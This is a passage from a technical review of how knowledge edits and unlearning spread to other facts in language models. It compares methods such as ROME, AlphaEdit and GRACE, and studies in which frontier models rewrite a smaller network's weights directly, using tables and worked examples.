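Their second study combined the record of earlier forgetting with a measure of text similarity trained on the same record. The combination did better than the record alone in eight of ten comparisons, but usually by very little. In the instruction-tuned model, adding the similarity measure raised the F-measure from 58.2% to 59.4% on familiar kinds of task and lowered it from 43.6% to 43.0% on new ones. In PreUnlearn, the full set of features did clearly better than the centroids for two of the three algorithms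 and made no difference for the third. That comparison is weaker evidence for the prediction because all the features describe texts and so belong to one kind of coupling.

The gains are mostly modest, as they were when Kagdi and colleagues combined vocabulary with change history. None of these papers combined GradSim with CLaRE, or either one with a record of earlier edits. Such a test would take fairly little work, since the researchers could reuse the same edits.

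### Influence that runs one way

The fourth prediction is that influence runs one way along a dependency. GradSim and CLaRE cannot represent this because they score pairs of facts by the cosine between two vectors, which is the same in either order. For example, DiCaprio's citizenship and language get the same score whichever one is edited.

A symmetric score can still rank the facts that one particular edit will affect, since the edited fact is the same throughout. It cannot show which of two facts is riskier to edit. Jin and Ren's first study derives a formula, for a small step of training on example A, that does distinguish them. In its simplest form, with one number for each example, it is:

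*change in B = change in A × (overlap of A and B) ÷ (overlap of A with itself)*

The overlaps are inner products of gradients. Suppose A and B have an overlap of 2, while A's overlap with itself is 4 and B's is 8. A training step that moves A by 1 moves B by 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5, but a step that moves B by 1 moves A by only 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25. The cosine is 0.35 in both directions, so it does not show this difference. ROME's fraction and the result that Dolgova and Stich derived for random labelling have the same form as these divisions.

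Several measures allow for some difference between the effect of unlearning A on B and the effect of unlearning B on A. PreUnlearn's auditor describes the forget set and the other set separately, so swapping them can change its prediction. This is useful because Su and colleagues found that some domains do more damage when unlearned, while others are more easily damaged. The product of strength and fragility also treats causing damage and being damaged as separate properties.

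The difference arises because one example has a larger gradient or a document is easily forgotten. As with ROME's fraction, it does not depend on which fact follows from which, so this is still not direction in the software sense.

A direct test would take pairs of facts, edit each fact in a separate copy of the model, and compare how much each edit affects the other fact. Some pairs should be ones where only one fact follows from the other. None of these papers reports such a test, so the evidence supports unequal influence between facts but leaves open whether the difference ever depends on which fact implies the other.

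### Choosing what to protect and what to test

Predicting which knowledge a change will affect can improve the change by showing what to protect. *What Should LLMs Forget* ranked the retained examples by the distance of their internal vectors from the forget set and trained Llama 3 8B more often on the closest ones. The score for retained knowledge rose from 61.6 to 67.7 with one reinforcement-learning algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, while forgetting stayed almost the same. The original model scored 87.6, so most of the damage remained. The ranking hardly changed during training, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between steps, so the researchers needed to calculate it only once.

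In their first study, Jin and Ren protected knowledge by mixing old examples into the training that corrected new errors, a method called replay. The table shows how much of its earlier accuracy BART0 lost after a series of corrections.

| Examples replayed | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| None | 9.3% |
| Random | 5.8% |
| Predicted from history | 4.6% |
| Predicted from history and trained vectors | 1.6% |
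| Those that corrections really did break | 0.9% |

The better predictor gave most of the benefit of knowing in advance what the model would forget. In the second study, replaying documents chosen using the record of earlier forgetting also reduced forgetting significantly more than random replay in most tests. Choosing documents by gradient similarity did not, which is consistent with its near-zero correlation with forgetting.

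Before unlearning, a developer can compare several possible forget sets. Su and colleagues suggest using the auditor to decide which sets to examine first, where to add retained data and which sets to reject. They do not intend it to replace a full evaluation after unlearning.

Baser and colleagues propose similar uses for CLaRE. They link all pairs of facts that score above 0.7 and look for clusters. One cluster in GPT-J contains 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 88% of its links join different subjects. A developer who protected only facts about the edited subject would miss nearly all the other facts in the cluster. The researchers also suggest testing editing methods first on the most connected facts, where an edit has the most neighbours to disturb. They have not yet built such protection into an editing method, so its benefit for fact edits is unknown.

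After an edit, a developer can also use the ranking to decide which tests to run first, as an engineer uses a call graph. In the invented example, the first 100 questions would reveal 30 of the 40 changed facts. The developer should also test a random sample of the 900 facts that the score did not flag, because they could not estimate the recall without one. Ten of those 900 facts changed, so a sample of 90 would contain one of them on average.

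## Can an edit be kept from spreading?

Software engineers limit the spread of a change mainly by how they initially divide a program into modules. They follow the principle of information hiding, which David Parnas introduced in a 1972 paper. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules Notes*, a summary of that paper, recommends listing the difficult design decisions that are likely to change, then designing each module to hide one of those decisions from the other modules. Code outside a module relies only on its interface, meaning the functions it offers and what they are specified to return.

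In the online shop, the unit used to store weights is a decision of this kind. If the weight function is specified to return kilograms, a programmer can store weights in grams and convert them inside the function, and the shipping code needs no change. The monthly report would still go wrong, because it bypasses the interface. In the original example, the programmer changed what the function returned, so the change passed through the interface to every caller.

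An ordinary language model has no such boundaries because all subjects share the same feed-forward matrices. Researchers have therefore tried other ways to limit an edit's reach, either after training or during it.

The goal of knowledge editing also differs slightly from Parnas's. A programmer who hides a decision in a module wants changes to that decision to have no effect outside the module, but a method that stopped a knowledge edit from spreading at all would also block the effects it should have elsewhere.

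### Finding where a fact is stored

One approach is to find the weights that hold a fact and change only those. In causal tracing, Meng and colleagues added noise to a subject's name, then restored one internal vector at a time. ROME edits a middle layer because causal tracing pointed there.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing is a good guide to where to edit. They found that they could also change a fact by editing weights outside the locations that tracing identified, and that tracing did not show which feed-forward layer was best to edit. They then tried variants of the task, such as erasing or amplifying a fact. In one variant, the tracing results were related to how well an edit worked, but the choice of layer was a far better predictor.

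This is possible because every layer adds to a running total. A vector added in a later layer can outweigh an answer from an earlier one, much as a programmer can correct a wrong shipping cost in the invoice code without changing the function that calculated it. Causal tracing shows which layers supply a fact in normal use, but not where a replacement would work best or do the least damage elsewhere.

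A particle-physics model provides some evidence on damage. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen (2026), in *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics*, repaired a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in high-energy collisions. Adding a single very weak photon to a jet, which should make almost no difference, cut the share of W-boson jets that the model recognised from 80% to 54%. By restoring the output of one attention head at a time, the researchers traced most of the fault to three heads. (An attention head is one of the units that bring in information from other tokens.)

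They then compared three repairs. The first removed the direction that each of the three heads used to detect weak particles. The second was fine-tuning. In the third, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 edited the weights directly without being told where the fault was. The table also shows how strongly the model responds to jet changes that should matter, as a percentage of its original response.

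| Repair | Parameters changed | Fault remaining | Response to real changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the three located heads | 1,533 | 11% | 78% |
| Edit by a language model | 10,122 | 5% | 101% |
| Fine-tuning | 63,240 | 6% | 90% |

The edit at the located heads was the smallest, but it disturbed the model's legitimate responses most. None of the language model's edits acted mainly on the head that contributed most to the fault. Most of them added a small detector for weak particles in an early layer and hid those particles from later layers. This is only one small model, and it handles particles instead of text, but the result is consistent with Hase and colleagues' finding that the place where a behaviour arises need not be the best place to change it.

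Even a correctly located neuron usually has several functions. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to stop models from reproducing passages of their training text. A neuron contributes its activation multiplied by an output vector. Some earlier methods set the activation to zero, which removes everything the neuron contributes. The new method instead changes the output vector in the way that best lowers one token's score while altering all other tokens' scores as little as possible. After at most five changes per passage, 24% of 634 passages were still recoverable from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The closest earlier method left 32% recoverable and used about 75 times as many changes.

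This update cannot isolate one token either, because a vocabulary has far more tokens than the model has dimensions. For each token, the formula gives the share of the requested change that the update achieves. These shares add up to the number of dimensions across the vocabulary, so with 50,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, the average share is about 8%. The update also slightly shifts other tokens' scores.

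### Protecting a sample of keys

AlphaEdit restricts the direction of an edit instead of its location. As Huang and colleagues set it out, the method first collects the keys of facts to preserve in a matrix *K*₀. It then builds a projector *P*, which removes from any key the part that lies in the directions those keys use. The directions that remain form the null space. AlphaEdit allows only weight changes *Δ* that act through this remaining part:

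*Δ = ΔP, and therefore ΔK₀ = 0*

The layer then returns exactly the same value as before for every key in the sample. Within this limit, the method looks for a small weight change that stores the new fact and does little to disturb the keys of earlier edits.

An example with three-entry keys shows what this protects. Suppose the sample contains (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), so *P* sets the first two entries of any key to zero. The edited key is (1,0,1). The table gives the fraction of the edit that reaches each of three other keys, with *C* in ROME's formula set to the identity and AlphaEdit's penalty on large changes left out.

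| Other key | In the sample? | ROME | With the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | Yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0,1,0) | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1,1) | No | 0.5 | 1 |

The projection protects both sampled keys completely, but the key outside the sample, (0,1,1), now receives the whole edit instead of half of it. This happens because the edit can act only through the third entry, which is the same in (0,1,1) and the edited key.

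The effect is larger when the edited key lies mostly in protected directions. If that key were (1,0,0.1), storing the full change would require weights ten times as large in the third direction, and an unsampled key (0,0,1) would receive ten times the intended change. The penalty on large changes prevents this, but then the edit stores only part of the new fact. If the edited key were (1,1,0), nothing would remain after the projection and no edit would be possible.

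Protection is also less exact in practice, because a large sample of real keys points at least slightly in almost every direction. The method therefore has to treat weakly used directions as unused.

These limits help to explain why AlphaEdit kept more of the edited subjects' other relations than ROME did in Llama 3, but disturbed more related facts in GPT-J than any of the other four methods. Most of those facts had the same subject as the edited fact, and so nearly the same key, and a projection can only separate facts whose keys differ. If the sample included DiCaprio's key, AlphaEdit could not change his citizenship, and if it did not, nothing would protect his birthplace.

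### Storing edits outside the weights

Another way to protect the existing knowledge is to leave the weights as they are. GRACE, which Hartvigsen and colleagues introduced in 2023, attaches a list of exceptions to one layer of the model. Each entry holds a key (an internal vector recorded when the model processed the edited prompt), a replacement value and a radius. For each new prompt, the method compares the current vector *h* with the nearest stored key:

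*layer output = stored value, if the distance from h to the key is within the radius; otherwise the usual output*

This is like leaving a function unchanged and adding a check in front of it that intercepts certain requests. Outside the radius, the model behaves exactly as before, so containment no longer depends on the edit having little overlap with other facts.

The radius also limits propagation that the developer wants. A question about DiCaprio's language produces a different vector from one about his citizenship. If that vector lies outside the radius, the model still answers "English". If the developer widens the radius to include it, the model gives the stored value, which encodes "Syria" rather than "Arabic". The list can cover more wordings of the same question, but it cannot derive the consequences of an edit.

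Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, tested GRACE and six other methods on changes to function interfaces. They altered functions that Python programs call, for example by renaming `tuple` to `create_tuple` or swapping the order of two inputs, and edited three models of about 7 billion parameters to use the new versions. They then ran the models' code in an environment where only the new versions worked. In each test, a model had five attempts per problem.

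Many of the solutions that passed the tests avoided the changed function. On problems where the unedited model had used the function, models edited with GRACE wrote code that passed the tests 38 to 48% of the time but used the new version correctly only 13 to 19% of the time. Fine-tuning did no better, at 17 to 18%, so storing edits outside the weights is not the only cause of the low figures. The researchers also wrote problems that required the changed function, and no method solved more than 20% of them. Those scores are all multiples of 10%, which suggests there were very few problems.

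### Many edits in a row

Keeping a model up to date would take many edits, and their side effects can build up, so Chhetri and colleagues also applied the changes one after another to the same model. FT-L is fine-tuning with a limit on how far the weights can move. A-GRACE adds a trained network to GRACE so that edits carry over to more prompts. MALMEN trains a second network to produce the weight changes. The table gives the range over the three models.

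| Method | Changed functions, one edit | Changed functions, many edits | Other functions, one edit | Other functions, many edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 64–69% | 52–58% | 83–93% | 81–95% |
| A-GRACE | 62–66% | 2–61% | 82–94% | 0–95% |
| FT-L | 63–68% | 26–42% | 80–92% | 33–40% |
| MALMEN | 44–57% | 0% | 61–68% | 0% |
| PMET | 25–65% | 0% | 37–91% | 0% |
| ROME | 26–55% | 0% | 36–75% | 0% |
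| MEMIT | 23–58% | 0% | 28–81% | 0% |

The unedited models score 100% on all of these problems when they use the original functions. After many edits with four of the five methods that change weights, the models could not solve any of the problems, including those unrelated to the changed functions. After PMET edits, one model wrote "def", the Python word that begins a function, over and over without spaces. The code compiled because "defdefdef" is a valid name in Python, but it did nothing useful.

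GRACE did almost as well on other functions after many edits as after one. Its losses there may not be side effects of editing. The unedited models scored exactly 100%, which suggests that the researchers kept only problems each model had already solved. A model that samples its answers would probably fail some of those on a second try, even without an edit.

The scores on changed functions need more caution because one of the five kinds of change adds an optional input, so code written for the old version still works. A model that ignored every edit could pass some of these tests, so GRACE's scores of 52 to 58% do not show that the models learned the new interface in half of the cases.

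This kind of containment can fail. A-GRACE also leaves the original weights unchanged, but its added network determines which prompts count as close to a stored edit. With many edits, two of the three models fell to 0% on other functions. The paper does not establish why, but the network may have matched unrelated prompts to stored edits.

A single edit with ROME, MEMIT or PMET also did considerable harm, more than the small losses Meng and colleagues found after editing single facts. This may be partly because each edit here had to make the model produce an entire modified program, while a fact edit changes a word or two. A program also fails its tests if one token is wrong, so a slight disturbance that would rarely change a one-word answer can break a long program. With many edits, the small overlaps that superposition produces also add up.

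### Building separation into training

All these methods try to contain an edit in a network that was not trained to keep its parts separate. Parnas's advice applies earlier, when somebody designs the program. The closest equivalent for a network is to train it so that different tasks use different weights.

Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023) did this for image classifiers in *Modularizing while Training*, borrowing the terms cohesion and coupling from software design. Cohesion is high if different images of the same class use the same kernels, which are small groups of weights that each detect a pattern. Coupling is low if images of different classes use different kernels. To measure the overlap between two sets of kernels, they divide the number they share by the number of distinct kernels across both. If the module for cats uses kernels 1, 2 and 3 and the module for ships uses 3, 4 and 5, their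 coupling is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2.

Training then minimises three quantities together:

*classification error + α × (lack of cohesion) + β × coupling*

The constants *α* and *β* set how much separation matters compared with accuracy. Across four networks and two datasets, separation lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points. The module for one class needed 14.6% of the kernels on average. Modules that earlier researchers extracted from normally trained networks needed 56.8% each, and any two modules of that size must share at least 13% of the network. Separation is therefore possible with a fairly small loss of accuracy, at least for classes of images. The researchers wanted modules that developers could reuse, and their results do not show whether changing one module leaves the others undisturbed. A language model also has no short list of classes into which its facts could be sorted.

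Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies this idea to language models. A developer labels some of the training text, such as articles on virology, and reserves part of the network for it. When the model trains on a labelled text, a mask blocks updates to the other weights, so most of what the model learns from that text goes into the reserved part. Deleting that part should remove the model's knowledge of the subject.

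In 2025, Shilov and colleagues used a refined version to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the biology by further training took seven times as many steps as it did after RMU, which suggests that the knowledge was really gone from the rest of the network. The method also handled labelling errors better than leaving biology out of the training data. But the developer has to choose the subjects before training, and separating a whole subject such as virology doesn't separate individual facts such as DiCaprio's citizenship and his birthplace.

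A third option is to prepare a network for edits during training, without deciding in advance what they will change. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) builds on Editable Neural Networks, a method that makes trial corrections during training so that a few later training steps can fix one prediction without harming others. The 2026 version uses trial edits of the kind language models make when they rewrite a network's weights directly. It deals with vision networks, so it is unknown whether the same training would protect facts in a language model.

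### Does a smaller edit spread less?

Weight-space programming offers a way to test whether an edit that changes only a few weights affects little else, because it produces edits of very different sizes for the same purpose. In this technique, which Takehi and colleagues described in November 2026, a language model inspects another network's weights and rewrites them directly, without gradients. Their editor, GPT-6 Astra, raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing about 0.016% of its parameters.

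In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) had four frontier models edit smaller models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The edits were meant to make the smaller models do simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, without examples in the prompt. The researchers measured damage by perplexity on ordinary text.

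| Values changed | Edits | Raised perplexity by more than 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100,000 | 44 | 0 |
| 100,000 to 10 million | 41 | 4 |
| More than 10 million | 14 | 5 |

Larger edits did damage more often, but size alone doesn't reliably predict how much damage a particular edit will do. One edit to a version of Llama changed 2.2 million values and raised perplexity from 12.9 to 270. An edit to Mistral changed 118 million values and left perplexity the same. Two other edits each changed about 9.7 million values in the same model. The edit to double numbers raised perplexity from 17 to 34, while the edit to add 7 to numbers raised it to more than 750,000.

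Harder tasks may also explain some of the pattern in the table, because the editors chose the size of each edit and tended to write large ones when a simple one did not work. The number of changed values also doesn't measure how far each value moved. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same tasks changed nearly all 494 million parameters, each by a small amount, and raised perplexity by less than 1%.

An edit's size did not predict its benefit either. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports three separate searches for an edit to improve the same model's mathematics. All three edits changed the same matrix, but one of 1,023 values raised the score by 29 points, one of 1.04 million values by 5 points and one of 1.98 million by 27.

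A small edit can have wide effects if it changes something that many tasks share. The edit for mathematics had beneficial ripple effects, improving scores on following instructions by 12 points and on university science problems by 20. According to Hu, Tang and colleagues, the edit by Takehi and colleagues worked mainly by stopping the model from looping without finishing its answer. Such a repair would help on any long problem, just as correcting a widely used function fixes every feature that calls it.

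In *Weight-Space Programming Changes How an LLM Uses Python for Computational Biology*, Sato (2026) also counted what was lost when Claude Opus 5.5 edited a small model to improve its answers to computational biology problems. Sato tested each of four edits on 150 attempts. The original model got 11 of the 150 right.

| Values changed | Answers that became correct | Answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
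| 1,019 | 14 | 6 |
| 64,409 | 16 | 5 |
| 616,799 | 16 | 5 |
| 51,892,555 | 12 | 9 |

The largest edit changed about 50,000 times as many values as the smallest but broke only three more answers. The model had so few correct answers to lose that this difference could easily be chance. Some of the losses are probably also chance, since any change to the weights alters which words the model samples. The test also covers only the kind of problem the edit was meant to improve, so it doesn't measure damage elsewhere.

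A developer also cannot rely on the editor to find a safe edit. In six of the 16 searches by Hu, Tang and colleagues, the editor kept the original weights because it could not confirm an improvement. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) conclude from 42 tasks that frontier models cannot yet patch language models or distinguish an impossible edit from a difficult one. Huang and colleagues address part of that problem in their own method with a gate that rejects edits with unreachable answers.

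### The same change with and without a condition

The better guide to damage in the experiments by Skianis and Likas was whether an edit included a condition for when it should act. Many of the editors' smaller edits rewrote a single feed-forward neuron, or a few of them. They replaced the neuron's incoming weights with a detector *k* for the format of the test prompts, and its outgoing weights with a vector *v* that makes the model perform the task. If *x* is the vector entering the layer, the neuron's contribution is roughly:

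*v, if the inner product of k and x is close to 1; otherwise at most about (inner product of k and x)² × v*

Squaring greatly reduces the effect of weak matches, so a prompt with an inner product of 0.1 receives at most about 1% of *v*. In ROME, the spread is instead proportional to the overlap. If *C* were the identity, a key of the same length as the edited key, with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to it, would receive 10% of the edit.

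Skianis and Likas also wrote scripts to make such edits automatically, one with the detector and one without. The version without the detector adds *v* to every text the model processes. Comparing the two comes close to the direct test of containment that the software studies lacked. The table gives averages for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and an original perplexity of 17.3. The last column shows how much accuracy fell on five other tasks when the prompt included examples of those tasks.

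| Edit | Values changed | Accuracy on the task | Perplexity | Loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a detector | 896 | 56% | 47.1 | 25.6 points |
| With a detector | 2,688 | 59% | 17.3 | 0.4 points |

The edit with the detector did almost no damage, even though it changed three times as many values as the edit without one, which nearly tripled perplexity. This is the most direct support for the containment prediction, because the main difference between the two edits is the detector, which limits when the edit acts. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers chose the layer and strength separately for each version and some runs did not finish. Both scripts also failed completely on arithmetic, so the averages describe a method that works only on some tasks.

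The detector responds to the format of a prompt more than to its subject. In the editors' own edits, the strongest neurons had a typical activation of 6.1 on the intended task, 4.0 on the five other tasks in the same format and 0 on ordinary text. The edits therefore protected ordinary text well but not similar prompts. One editor, Gemini 4 Argon, produced a group of edits that lowered the model's scores on the other tasks by an average of 13 points, and two of those edits changed only 4,478 values. A perplexity check on ordinary text would usually not have detected this loss.

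A narrow condition also restricts where an edit works. GPT-6 Astra's edits reached 93% accuracy in the format the editor had been given, but 13% when the researchers wrote the same request as a question and answer. When they told the editor that it would be scored on four wordings, average accuracy on them rose from 32% to 78%. But the typical edit grew from about 0.5 million values to 8.7 million, accuracy in the original format fell to 84%, and average perplexity rose from 17.5 to 19.9. On five further wordings that the editor had not been told about, accuracy was only 21%.
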